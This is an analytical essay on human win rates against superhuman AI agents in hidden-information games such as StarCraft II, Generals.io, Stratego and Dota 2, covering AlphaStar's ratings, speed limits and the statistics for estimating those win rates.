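where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A lead of 100 points gives a 57% chance of winning, compared with 64% for 100 Elo points. To check their method, the researchers applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got a rating of 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's best. By the same formula, a player rated 7,000 would win about 90% of games against even the Protoss agent.

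AlphaStar was therefore not superior to the best professionals even in the weakest sense of the term, which requires winning more than half its games against them. It won two thirds of its ladder games because most of its opponents were weaker than those professionals. The average opponent's rating, estimated from AlphaStar's ratings and results, was roughly 5,700 to 5,900. If every opponent had been at TLO's level, AlphaStar would have won about one third of its games instead of two thirds. Differences in opponents' strength also explain why the Terran and Zerg agents won equally often but have ratings 213 points apart.

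The ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. Most of those 90,000 or so players are amateurs, however, and even the top 0.15% includes about 135 accounts. According to Fortune, project co-lead Oriol Vinyals told reporters that probably 50 to 100 players in the world could still beat AlphaStar. He presumably meant players who would win most of their games against it, since many more could win a single game.

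In Scientific American, the AI researcher Jon Dodge described AlphaStar as essentially superhuman. But Dave Churchill, who also works on game AI, said it was not even close to the level of a world champion, and the ratings support his view.

AlphaStar's win rate closely followed the rating formula, as did the win rates of humans rated above 6,000, so there is no sign that weaker players beat it unusually often. But 90 games are too few to show whether much weaker players would still win occasionally, as they would if StarCraft had a high minimum human win rate.

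As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, their blind, one-off games also did not directly measure how AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly. The humans did not know they were facing an AI, and AlphaStar had no information about who they were. Professionals preparing for a tournament can study one opponent for weeks, as Flash did before beating Stork, but someone who played AlphaStar once on the ladder could not notice whether it kept opening the same way.

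DeepMind had trouble keeping its tests secret. During an earlier round, players noticed three accounts that had all played the same number of games over a similar period, and saw actions in the replays that would be very difficult for a person. DeepMind stopped that round after 50 games and later spread the final games over more accounts.

AlphaStar also played on only four maps. Blizzard had changed the set of seven ladder maps a few weeks before the test, and the researchers used the four that remained from the old set instead of retraining it. Human players can rule out some maps too, so this was a small advantage at most.

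Visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, could play AlphaStar on 1 and 2 November 2019 (Mamiit, *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*). Serral, one of the best players in the world, also played it there, but DeepMind does not seem to have published the scores. Even with the scores, a few casual games at a public stand would be weak evidence of AlphaStar's strength.

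### What kinds of games AlphaStar lost

To estimate how many games humans would win against a better AI, we would need to know why AlphaStar lost. DeepMind published the replays of all its ladder games, but nobody seems to have sorted the 29 losses by cause. Players and researchers have described only a few of them or given general impressions.

MaNa's win is the clearest example of AlphaStar's repeated trouble with unfamiliar strategies. The professional player Raza Sekha described a ladder game that AlphaStar lost to an army of only flying units. It lost partly because many ground units can't shoot upwards. But few players use such an army, and a strong opponent who saw it coming would normally build units that can attack it. Churchill also thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

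Other losses seem to have involved tactical blunders. In one long game between AlphaStar's Terran and a human Zerg, a viewer thought AlphaStar fell for the same kind of trap several times, leaving a base undefended to chase small groups of units. If so, this was also a repeated flaw, because a human who knew about it could set the trap in every game.

No well-known loss is clearly an unlucky guess, but there may have been some. People are more likely to talk about a strange defeat than an ordinary one, and unlucky guesses are hard to recognise in a replay. Suppose AlphaStar opened greedily and lost to a rush. The replay would look the same whether it opened that way in one game out of eight, as part of a sound mix of builds, or in every game. In the first case, the loss was an occasional result of a good strategy, while in the second it came from a flaw that opponents could exploit.

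Many more games against the agent would settle the question, because human players could see which builds it chooses and try the same rush again. DeepMind released the replays and an outline of the code, but not the trained agents, so outsiders can't run this test.

### Speed and precision

AlphaStar receives a list of units with their positions and condition, and sends its commands directly to the game instead of using a mouse and keyboard, so it never hits the wrong key. In the ten games of December 2018, it also didn't have to spend commands on looking around the map. From the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's ten wins, people disputed how many came from these advantages.

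DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions. It averaged about 280 actions a minute in these matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. TLO's figure is misleadingly high because he used keys that repeat rapidly. MaNa praised AlphaStar's advanced moves and the variety of its strategies. Speed alone is also not enough to win. Korzekwa notes that simple programs have long been able to control dozens of units individually in battle, which no human can do, yet could not win a match against a highly skilled player.

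Critics replied that average action rates were the wrong measure, because a few seconds of perfect control in a battle can decide a game. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar to 50 actions in any five seconds, a rate of 600 a minute, but it could take all 50 in a single second. Humans also reach high rates, but often with actions that achieve little. In MaNa's second game, his rate peaked at 615 actions a minute early on, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's peak was lower, at 495, but it came during the battle that probably decided the game.

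Korzekwa compared battles in MaNa's five losses to AlphaStar with battles in 15 games between human professionals. The humans usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he found no clear case of a human exceeding about 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. One professional won a game without exceeding 215 in any battle that Korzekwa checked, so a player does not need AlphaStar's speed to win at that level. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics believed.

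That seems the more plausible view. DeepMind's main evidence against it was the internal rating of the agent with the camera, but the agents with and without the camera could both act in fast bursts, so comparing them can show the effect of the camera but not of speed. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

For the ladder games, DeepMind gave all the agents a camera and limited them to 22 different actions in any five seconds. Depending on race, they averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute by the game's own count, while human players averaged 234 to 317. AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It also decided in advance when to look next. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but sometimes lasted several seconds, so AlphaStar could be slow to notice something unexpected.

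AlphaStar's controls and information still differed from a human's. It could select any group of units anywhere on the map, while a human has to drag a box around them or assign them to a key beforehand. It also received exact information that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon a visible enemy unit could fire again. But it aimed less precisely than a human at points inside the camera's view. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, called the result "very fair" and said that AlphaStar did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places. He knew the system well, but he was also a member of the team and an author of the paper.

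Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the limit on actions mattered by training agents with different limits in a simplified setting with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. Tighter limits made the agents considerably weaker. Surprisingly, looser limits also made them weaker. The researchers suggest that an agent allowed to act faster may spend its training perfecting its control in battle instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

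Despite this result, speed may still help against people. The researchers rated the agents by their games against other agents, and trained them for much less time than the final AlphaStar. A fast agent with more training might have learned both good control and good strategy. An agent that relies on control might also do better against humans, who can't match that control, than against other programs.

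In another test, agents that had only imitated human games beat one of StarCraft II's built-in opponents 96% of the time without the camera and 87% with it, a difference of about 220 Elo points. If removing the camera gave a similar advantage against people, the human win rate could fall from 30% to about 11% with no change in the AI's strategy.

A large execution advantage can hide how much lucky guesses matter in StarCraft. An AI that controls its army much better than its opponent can win even with the wrong build, so the results don't reflect the human's good guess. MaNa said after playing AlphaStar that he had realised how much he relied on forcing opponents into mistakes. So AlphaStar's 10–0 record in December 2018 is weak evidence that builds and hidden information matter little. Humans would win more games under a strict speed limit, but some of those wins would result from the limit.

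The right limits on a StarCraft AI's speed and precision depend on what the match is meant to measure. Nobody slows down a chess engine's calculations to make the match fair, and an AI that wins by controlling its units better is better at StarCraft. But testing whether it also makes better decisions requires keeping its speed and precision close to human levels.

### The record since 2019

After the ladder games, DeepMind said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. AlphaStar never played a long series against the world's best players under the new limits. Most respondents to an informal survey Korzekwa ran in early 2019 expected that within two years some AI would beat the best humans with no doubts about speed or the camera. No public match seems to have shown this, perhaps mainly because DeepMind, the laboratory most likely to do it, had stopped trying.

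Other groups continued this work on a smaller scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a StarCraft II agent from the Chinese company Tencent that also learned in a league. During its 57 days of training, the developers tested it against four players from the two highest ranks, Master and Grandmaster, and it lost one match, to a Grandmaster. The two Grandmasters played over a remote connection, which can slow a human's commands. According to one comment from the players, the agent could "play with diverse strategies across matches", which would make it harder to counter. The test was too small to measure how often professionals would win.

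The later agents DI-star and ROA-Star also trained in leagues. As of December 2026, no AI seems to have played a series of even 50 games against one of the world's current top StarCraft professionals, so the human win rate that matters most is still unknown. AlphaStar's results are seven years old, which makes them a poor guide to what a laboratory could achieve with today's methods and computing power.

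Much of the recent work uses language models, mostly tested against the game's built-in opponents. The agent in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) played 40 games at each of two mid-range difficulty levels, against opponents using five set strategies, including rushes and air attacks. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports that a small language model with extra training won 73% of its games at level 7, the hardest level at which the built-in opponent does not cheat. DeepMind had rated that opponent at around gold level, the third lowest of the seven human leagues, and AlphaStar beat it in about 95% of games after learning only from human replays. These results help compare language models with one another, but the opponents are far too weak to show how the models would fare against professionals.

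In a newer test, language models write a program to play StarCraft instead of playing the game themselves. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a Protoss program for Brood War. The models started with a program that could only collect minerals, and they could test their changes in practice games. Each model did this five times, and every finished program played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of them competitive programs written by people.

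The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest programs, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. It won so few even though the models could practise against the same programs beforehand and look for counter-builds. The three maps also had only two starting positions each, so finding the opponent's base involved no luck. The models that practised most against the strongest programs generally did best.

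An hour is very little time to write a program that can compete with the best human-written ones, and McPheeters accepts that the limit partly explains the result. The result measures how well models write and improve code under time pressure, not how well they could play StarCraft after months of training. It also doesn't directly show how the programs would do against people. The three strong programs don't have to play at human speed, and a program that beats them could still have a weakness that a human would find in a few games. Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no program before AlphaStar had beaten a professional, or even a strong casual player, although the best could carry out tens of thousands of actions a minute.

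## Win rates of superhuman agents in other hidden-information games

Researchers have run long series of matches between AI agents and top humans in a few other hidden-information games, but not yet in StarCraft. The longest are in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game like StarCraft but much simpler.

### How Generals.io works

Each player starts with one general, a cell they have to protect, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Mountains block about a fifth of the cells. Nine to eleven other cells are castles, which nobody owns at first and which hold 40 to 50 units each.

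Each turn lasts half a second. Both players move at the same time, and each can move either half or all but one of the units in one of their cells to a neighbouring cell. When opposing armies meet, their units cancel out one for one. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Generals and captured castles each produce one unit every second turn, and every cell a player owns gains one more unit every 50 turns.

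Taking a castle is much like building an early second base in StarCraft. It uses up 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every two turns, so the player needs 80 to 100 turns to recover them. For most of a minute, the player has a smaller army than an opponent who kept their units, and loses if that opponent attacks before then.

Players see only their own cells and the cells around them. A scoreboard shows how much land and how many units the opponent has in total, but not where they are. A player may know that the opponent has 60 units without knowing whether they are guarding the opponent's general or about to attack.

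The random map and starting positions in Generals.io can give one player only a limited advantage, because the generals always start at least 17 steps apart and each has a castle within six steps. All later luck comes from guessing. For example, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the AI project, describes players who march deep into the fog without knowing whether they will find the enemy general or just lose the army.

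### Training without a league

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, described an earlier agent, zero v3, which first learned to imitate strong human players and then played against copies of itself. Self-play alone turned it into an all-out attacker. According to the walkthrough, it climbed from about 150th place on the public ladder to about 100th this way, but people who knew how to defend could beat it. The researchers then added rewards for gaining land and units during the game and trained the agent against several opponents with different styles, after which it reached the top 25.

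The 2026 agent used none of these aids. It started from random moves, played only against its current self and received a reward only for winning. After each batch of games, the training program made moves more likely if they had turned out better than expected and less likely if worse. A random player almost never finds a distant general, so Straka and colleagues began with the generals two to six steps apart and widened the gap each time the agent could win 60% of games against a random opponent.

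This kind of training could have produced the cycles that DeepMind built AlphaStar's league to avoid. A small bonus for unpredictable play helped keep the agent from settling on one narrow style. For ladder play, the researchers also replaced the newest version of the network with a running average over about the last thousand rounds of training. They suspect the average keeps defences against styles the newest version no longer meets. In three training runs, the averaged network finished about 32 Elo points ahead of the newest one.

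The run took seven days on four graphics processors, far more computing than zero v3 had. The earlier agent's reckless attacks therefore probably came from too little training, and its losses to patient defenders are weak evidence of how many games a better agent must lose.

### Two months on the public ladder

From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the agent played on the ladder through two accounts, running on a laptop. It needed about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, but like everyone else it could make only one move per turn, so speed helped it much less than it had helped AlphaStar. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and led the ten weekly tables by between 2.7 and 20.4 rating points. Its results against humans, grouped by the opponent's rating at the time, were:

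| Opponent's rating | Games | Won by the agent | Won by the human | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 48 | 30.4% |
| 90 to 99 | 330 | 263 | 67 | 20.3% |
| 80 to 89 | 235 | 198 | 37 | 15.7% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 40 | 11.6% |
| All humans | 1,069 | 877 | 192 | 18.0% |

The site doesn't use Elo ratings, so Straka and colleagues calculated them from all 173,776 ranked games that people and bots played in the two months. With the setting that gives the most weight to older games, the agent was rated 154 points above the next player. That lead corresponds to an expected score of 71%, close to the 69.6% the agent achieved against the top group. The agent also ranked first with settings that give more weight to recent games, but with less certainty.

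Including 15 games played after the two months, the agent beat the two highest-rated humans, Mithraaaa by 189 games to 67 and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time. Mithraaaa won 26% of the games and shimatetsu 36%, although 50 games are too few to show that shimatetsu is stronger against the agent.

Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for an exploitable weakness. A trick as reliable as the ring attack on KataGo would have raised Mithraaaa's win rate far above 26%, at least once Mithraaaa had learned it. Mithraaaa won two of the seven games after the two months, so there is no sign of a late discovery. A harder trick, or one that only a computer could find, could still exist.

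### Why weaker players won more than one game in ten

Players rated below 80 won a surprisingly high 11.6% of their games against an agent that beats the best human about three times in four. The best players on the site won 30.4%. By the Elo formula, that difference corresponds to only about 210 points, which is a small gap between the site's best players and its lowest group.

Some of these players were probably stronger than their ratings. The site is deliberately cautious and displays its skill estimate minus three times the estimate's uncertainty. A strong player with a new account therefore starts with a low rating, which rises as they play more. Ratings also fall by about a point a day after two days without play, and the site started a new season in the middle of the test. Two regular opponents whose ratings never exceeded 75 in these games won only one of 24 between them. That fits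 this explanation, but it would also happen fairly often if their true win rate were 11.6%.

Technical failures may account for a few more wins. The agent lost one game in a separate match because its connection failed, and 11 of the 1,147 rated games contain no moves.

The remaining wins must come from the game itself or from the agent's mistakes, and the published totals don't show how many come from each. Some must come from the game itself. Even a perfect player probably has to leave the general exposed at times, like the king in fog of war chess, because guarding it constantly would slow expansion too much. A weak player who marches across the map in every game will occasionally arrive while the general is exposed.

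The win rates in the table limit the share of games that pure luck could decide. A human would win half of any games settled by coin toss, so a human win rate of 11.6% means that at most about 23% of games are settled that way. The share is probably lower for players who really are weak.

Results against earlier bots also suggest that fog and random maps do not give every weaker opponent one win in ten. The agent won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, which checks about 30 hand-written plans in a fixed order and uses the first that applies. It also beat zero v3 by 22 games to 1, with the only loss due to the connection failure. If each bot had an 11.6% chance of winning each game, the two would lose all 35 properly completed games only about 1.3% of the time.

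The zero v3 result is odd because that bot had ranked among the top 25 players, well above most of the humans who won more often. Non-transitivity may explain it. The bot's style may work well against people, but the new agent may have learned to beat it in training, whereas even a mediocre human can try something unusual. The difference could still be chance, and not every bot did badly, since a third, peacemaker 2, won 7 of 39 games (18%).

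### Stratego

Win rates in Stratego reflect a different kind of hidden information, the identities of the opponent's pieces. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both. The lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. The player who captures the enemy flag wins. The hidden pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways.

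For years the best Stratego programs lost to the best humans. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on an internet platform but did not overtake the leading players (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

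Ataraxos learned by self-play. Its strategy changed in large steps early in training and smaller steps later, which kept it from cycling between strategies. Obscuro can list every position consistent with its observations, but Stratego has far too many such positions to list. Ataraxos instead uses a second neural network, trained on self-play games, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples many possible arrangements from this network, plays each candidate move forward from them, and raises the probability of the moves that turn out best. It then picks a move at random according to these probabilities. A move takes about 1.3 seconds on average, less than people usually need.

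Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee.

Niemeijer's score was therefore

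(1 + 4 × ½) / 20 = 15%,

but his win rate was only 1/20, or 5%. Confusing the two would make a large difference. A score of 15% corresponds to an Elo gap of about 300 points, while someone who mistook the 5% for a score would calculate a gap of more than 500. In the other direction, someone who read "85%" as the share of games that Ataraxos won would conclude that Niemeijer had won three games instead of one.

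Sokota and colleagues chose a long series partly because playing Stratego well requires so much randomisation that competent players beat top players more often than in chess. Visitors to the 2025 world championship won two of 40 games against Ataraxos (5%) and drew none. Most of them were presumably weaker than Niemeijer, but he won too few games for a reliable comparison of the two win rates.

Barrage Stratego is a shorter version of the game in which each player has only eight pieces. An agent trained with the same methods won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time Barrage world champions, but by a much smaller margin. The significance level that Sokota and colleagues report for the 200 games corresponds to winning roughly 65% of those that did not end in a draw. The researchers say that Barrage requires more risks and bluffs and that its results are more random. A player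 with eight pieces also has fewer chances to recover from a wrong guess. The margin may instead have been smaller because the Barrage agent was further from perfect play, but comparing the two versions of Stratego is still better evidence about the effect of a game's rules than comparing Stratego with a game like Dota 2.

### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold to make it stronger. A team can see only the areas near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. It trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

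On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Two games are very little evidence of OG's chances in a longer series. A program that won only two thirds of its games against OG would have won the first two 44% of the time. They also played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without some items, which left a human team fewer ways to surprise the AI.

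OpenAI then let anyone play against it from 18 to 21 April to find out whether people could exploit it. Players had exploited an earlier bot for one-on-one games in 2017, when OpenAI invited them at a tournament to beat it by any means possible. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes one trick they found in over 1,000 games, which was to lure the game's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player until dozens were following.

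OpenAI Five did much better, losing 42 of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, a human win rate of 0.6%. But 3,140 of its wins were games that the humans abandoned, sometimes before play began. Without those, humans won 42 of 4,117 games, or 1.0%. Most of the teams were probably amateurs, so this is not the win rate a professional team would have had. Still, it shows that weak players don't necessarily win often in a game with hidden information. Dota 2 games usually last about 45 minutes, which gives the stronger side plenty of time to recover from a bad guess.

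Humans first beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*.

One team won ten games, almost a quarter of all the human wins. GamesBeat reports that the most persistent player spent nearly 30 hours in the test. That is enough time for about 60 half-hour games, so the team probably won at least one in six. No team would have done this well if every team had the same chance of winning. The team was either much stronger than the rest or had found something that worked repeatedly, although OpenAI's Greg Brockman said nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

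Reports of the other repeat winners are slightly inconsistent. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three more teams won three games in a row. If 29 teams won at least once, as Berner and colleagues report, humans would have won at least 44 games instead of 42. The sources may have counted teams differently when players changed partners.

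No comparable test seems to have taken place in 2026. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that in November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team in League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the AI would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and would react and click no faster than a person. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that anyone has played the match.

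### Results against the best humans

The table below lists the main results against leading players. It also includes AlphaStar's games on the StarCraft II ladder, where most opponents were weaker than leading players.

| Game and AI | Human opponent | AI wins | Draws | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io, 2026 agent | Mithraaaa | 189 | 0 | 67 | 26% |
| Generals.io, 2026 agent | shimatetsu | 32 | 0 | 18 | 36% |
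| Stratego, Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| Fog of war chess, Obscuro | Top-ranked player | 16 | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | OG | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar (2018–19) | MaNa | 5 | 0 | 1 | 17% |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar (2019 ladder) | High-ranked players | 61 | 0 | 29 | 32% |

The win rates in the last column depend at least as much on how good each AI was as on luck, so they don't rank the games by luck, with Generals.io at one end and Dota 2 at the other. The large drop between Obscuro's predecessor and Obscuro showed how much the AI's strength matters. AlphaStar was weaker than the best professionals when it played on the ladder, so many of its losses were not due to luck.

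The human opponents also differed in skill and in how well they could prepare. StarCraft II and Dota 2 have full-time professionals, while Generals.io has a community of several thousand players. Niemeijer had three weeks to study one unchanging opponent, but MaNa met a different agent in every game.

Speed probably decided many of AlphaStar's early games, but it matters much less in Generals.io and Stratego. Thinking time also differed, with the top fog of war chess player getting three minutes per game plus two seconds a move, and Niemeijer getting 15 minutes plus three seconds a move.

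Several rows also contain very few games. A second win for Niemeijer would have doubled the human win rate in Stratego, and one win for OG would have raised the rate in Dota 2 from zero to at least a third.

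## How to estimate the human win rate that remains

A useful estimate of the human win rate in StarCraft will require far more than 20 games, all played under the same conditions.

### Fixing the conditions

The organisers first have to choose the human players, the version of the AI, the races, the maps, and the limits on how fast the AI can act and how much it can see. *Using Logistic Regression to Analyze the Balance of a Game* (2011) shows one way to allow for maps and races in StarCraft II. It fits results with the formula

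ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b + m,

where p is the first player's chance of winning, a and b are the strengths of the two players, and m depends on the map and both players' races. For Zerg against Terran on a map called Xel'Naga Caverns, m is 0.0632, which turns an even chance into 51.6%. That is a small effect, but an AI might do much worse on a map it had never trained on. Three races on each side make nine match-ups, so a first study would do better to measure one of them well.

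The AI must not change during the series. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 20 days in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain that each night Libratus worked out better replies to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most that day, so the result is an average over many slightly different programs.

The organisers also have to decide whether the humans may study the AI. The best plan is to measure two win rates, one for players meeting the AI for the first time and one for players who have had, say, a month to study its replays and play unlimited practice games against it.

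Finally, they should fix the number of games in advance. Suppose many players each have a 10% chance of winning a game, and each plays until their first win. Their recorded win rates will average 26%.

### How many games it takes

A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to show the uncertainty in a win rate. The Clopper-Pearson method computes one exactly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of wins. The interval includes every win rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. Humans won one of 11 games against AlphaStar in 2018 and 2019. If their true win rate were 41%, they would have had about a 2.5% chance of winning at most one game, and if it were 0.2%, about a 2.5% chance of winning at least one. The interval therefore runs from 0.2% to 41%.

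| Series | Human wins | Human win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa | 1 of 11 | 9% | 0.2% to 41% |
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| Obscuro against the top-ranked player | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| AlphaStar on the ladder | 29 of 90 | 32% | 23% to 43% |
| Generals.io agent against Mithraaaa | 67 of 256 | 26% | 21% to 32% |

These intervals assume that every game has the same chance of a human win and that no game affects another. The AlphaStar results violate the first assumption because they combine different agents and different opponents. The uncertainty about any one agent playing any one person is larger than the table shows.

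Games played close together may also have similar results, because players have good and bad days. Straka and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole days of play instead of single games when they estimated the uncertainty in their agent's first place in the Elo ratings. With the setting that gives recent games the most weight, they found a 25% chance that some other player was rated at least as high. In a StarCraft series with only a few professionals, it would make sense to resample by player too, since 200 games by one person are weak evidence of how anyone else would perform.

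If the humans win none of n games, we can be 95% confident that their win rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Thirty games without a human win therefore rule out only rates above about 10%. (At exactly 10%, the humans would win none of the 30 games 4% of the time.) Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 games without a human win.

It takes about 180 games to tell a human win rate of 1% from one of 5%. In 181 games, we would expect about two human wins at 1% and nine at 5%. If we conclude that the rate is 1% when the humans win at most four games, and 5% otherwise, we will be right at least 95% of the time, whichever rate is true. At 12 minutes a game, the test would take about 36 hours of play, which is practical if several professionals share it. A precise estimate of a very low rate takes much longer. Even after 400 games, four human wins would leave a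 range of 0.3% to 2.5%.

### Predicting the win rate from ratings

Ratings make it possible to use games against weaker players, whose time is cheaper. Suppose that a group of good players wins 5% of games against an AI, and that the world champion is rated 200 Elo points above them. A 200-point gap multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, or 3.16. The champion's odds against the AI would then be

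3.16 × 5/95 = 0.166,

which is a win rate of 14%. The same method can predict how humans would do against a future version of the AI, once its developers know how often the new version beats the old one.

The method fails if luck decides some of the games. Suppose that a coin toss decides 10% of games and that the best humans now win 30%. The developers then improve the AI so much that its odds in the other 90% of games become ten times as good. Because of the coin tosses, the new version beats the old one in only 86.8% of games, a lead of 327 Elo points. The developers use this lead to predict the human win rate, and later repeat the process with a second improvement of the same size:

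| | Predicted from Elo | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 30% | 30% |
| After one improvement | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| After two improvements | 1.0% | 5.3% |

After one step the prediction is a little too low, and after two it is wrong by a factor of five. The error grows as the developers extrapolate further.

The remedy is to add a lapse term, which is an allowance for games that skill does not decide. (Psychologists use a similar allowance for trials in which a subject was not paying attention.) Cowan (2023), in *Paired comparisons for games of chance*, imagines a game that is chess with probability β and a coin toss otherwise. The predicted win rate is then

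β × (prediction from ratings) + (1 − β)/2,

which is the earlier formula for chance with L = 1 − β. Cowan's rating system lets the curve that relates skill to results differ from game to game. In the online card game Duelyst II, it worked better than Glicko2, a widely used system that makes no such allowance.

A researcher could estimate the lapse term, L, for StarCraft from how often the weaker player wins in professional games between players of very different strength. If this upset rate keeps falling as the rating gap grows, L is small. If it levels off at 3%, L is about 6%.

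Aligulac, a website that collects professional StarCraft II results and rates the players, has suitable data. Games among the best players would help little because they are too evenly matched. In *Aligulac May 15 list forggeddon averted for now*, one of the site's regular ranking posts, only 96 points separate the first player from the eighth. The early rounds of open tournaments would contain more one-sided pairings.

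No plot of upsets against rating gaps seems to exist for StarCraft II, but the predictions by Lee and Chen give a loose upper limit on the share of matches decided by pure chance. Their better model correctly predicted the winner of 76.6% of professional matches outside its training data. No model can correctly predict more than half of coin tosses in the long run, so at most about 47% of these matches can be coin tosses. The true share is probably much lower, since many of the wrong predictions must involve players of nearly equal strength.

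Even a good plot of upsets among professionals would be only a rough guide to how often they would beat an AI. Some upsets happen because a player's rating is wrong, as with a strong newcomer who has played few rated games. Others happen because the favourite is tired or ill, which does not happen to an AI. An AI that scouts better than any human might lose fewer games to surprise builds than a human favourite. The plot would also not show an AI's exploitable weaknesses.

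Cycles cause a different kind of error. An AI that always opened with a greedy build could earn a high rating on a ladder where few people rush, then lose most of its games to a lower-rated player who always rushes. A lapse term would not help, because these losses would not be random. Lee and Chen point out that no true overall ranking exists when results contain cycles, but that a player's average strength against a stated group is still well defined. A human win rate measured from the AI's games against the group of interest is therefore still valid, but one inferred from its games against a different group may not be.

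The third problem is that ratings describe past games, so they don't account for what people later learn about beating an AI. Before anyone knew the ring attack, KataGo's rating would have implied that amateurs had almost no chance against it. Ratings are best used only to predict how people would do in their first games against an AI.

### Telling luck from weakness

To tell whether the human wins were lucky or came from a flaw in the AI, a researcher needs evidence other than more games of the same kind. Cowan shows that the standard Elo formula follows from two different assumptions. Either each player always performs at their own fixed level and the game contains luck, or the players' performances vary and the better performance always wins. The results look the same under both assumptions.

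**Early and late games.** If a human finds an exploitable weakness during a long series, they should win more of the later games than the earlier ones. Straka and colleagues released the replays of their agent's games, so anyone could make this comparison for Mithraaaa. But the test is not very sensitive. A rise from 26 wins in the first 128 games (20%) to 41 in the last 128 (32%) would be only just statistically significant.

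The human win rate can rise because players find a weakness in the AI or because they get better at the game by playing a strong opponent. In a symmetric game, even an AI that plays a perfect equilibrium strategy would win only half its games against a human who had learned to play perfectly. A human win rate that settles clearly above 50% proves a weakness, because no opponent can do that against an equilibrium strategy. For smaller rises, the organisers could switch to a different AI of similar strength. If the human's improvement disappears, it probably came from learning the first AI's habits.

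A flat win rate shows only that this player found no weakness in the AI. It shows even less if the AI's mistakes are corrected during the match, whether by its developers or automatically, as with Libratus.

**Exploiters.** A more thorough test is to freeze the AI and train another program to beat it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a simpler test for poker. A program called local best response is given the probability that the AI takes each action with each hand. It calculates which hands the AI probably holds, then picks the best reply assuming nobody will bet again. Against three programs from the annual computer poker competition, it won more than four times as much as it would have won if they had folded every hand, but it lost to the poker program DeepStack.

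The researchers concluded that either DeepStack was much harder to exploit or exploiting it required a cleverer attacker. Any failed attack is ambiguous in this way. A successful attack proves that the AI has a weakness, but not that people can exploit it. For StarCraft, the attacking program should therefore have the same speed limits as a human, and professionals should then try to copy what it does.

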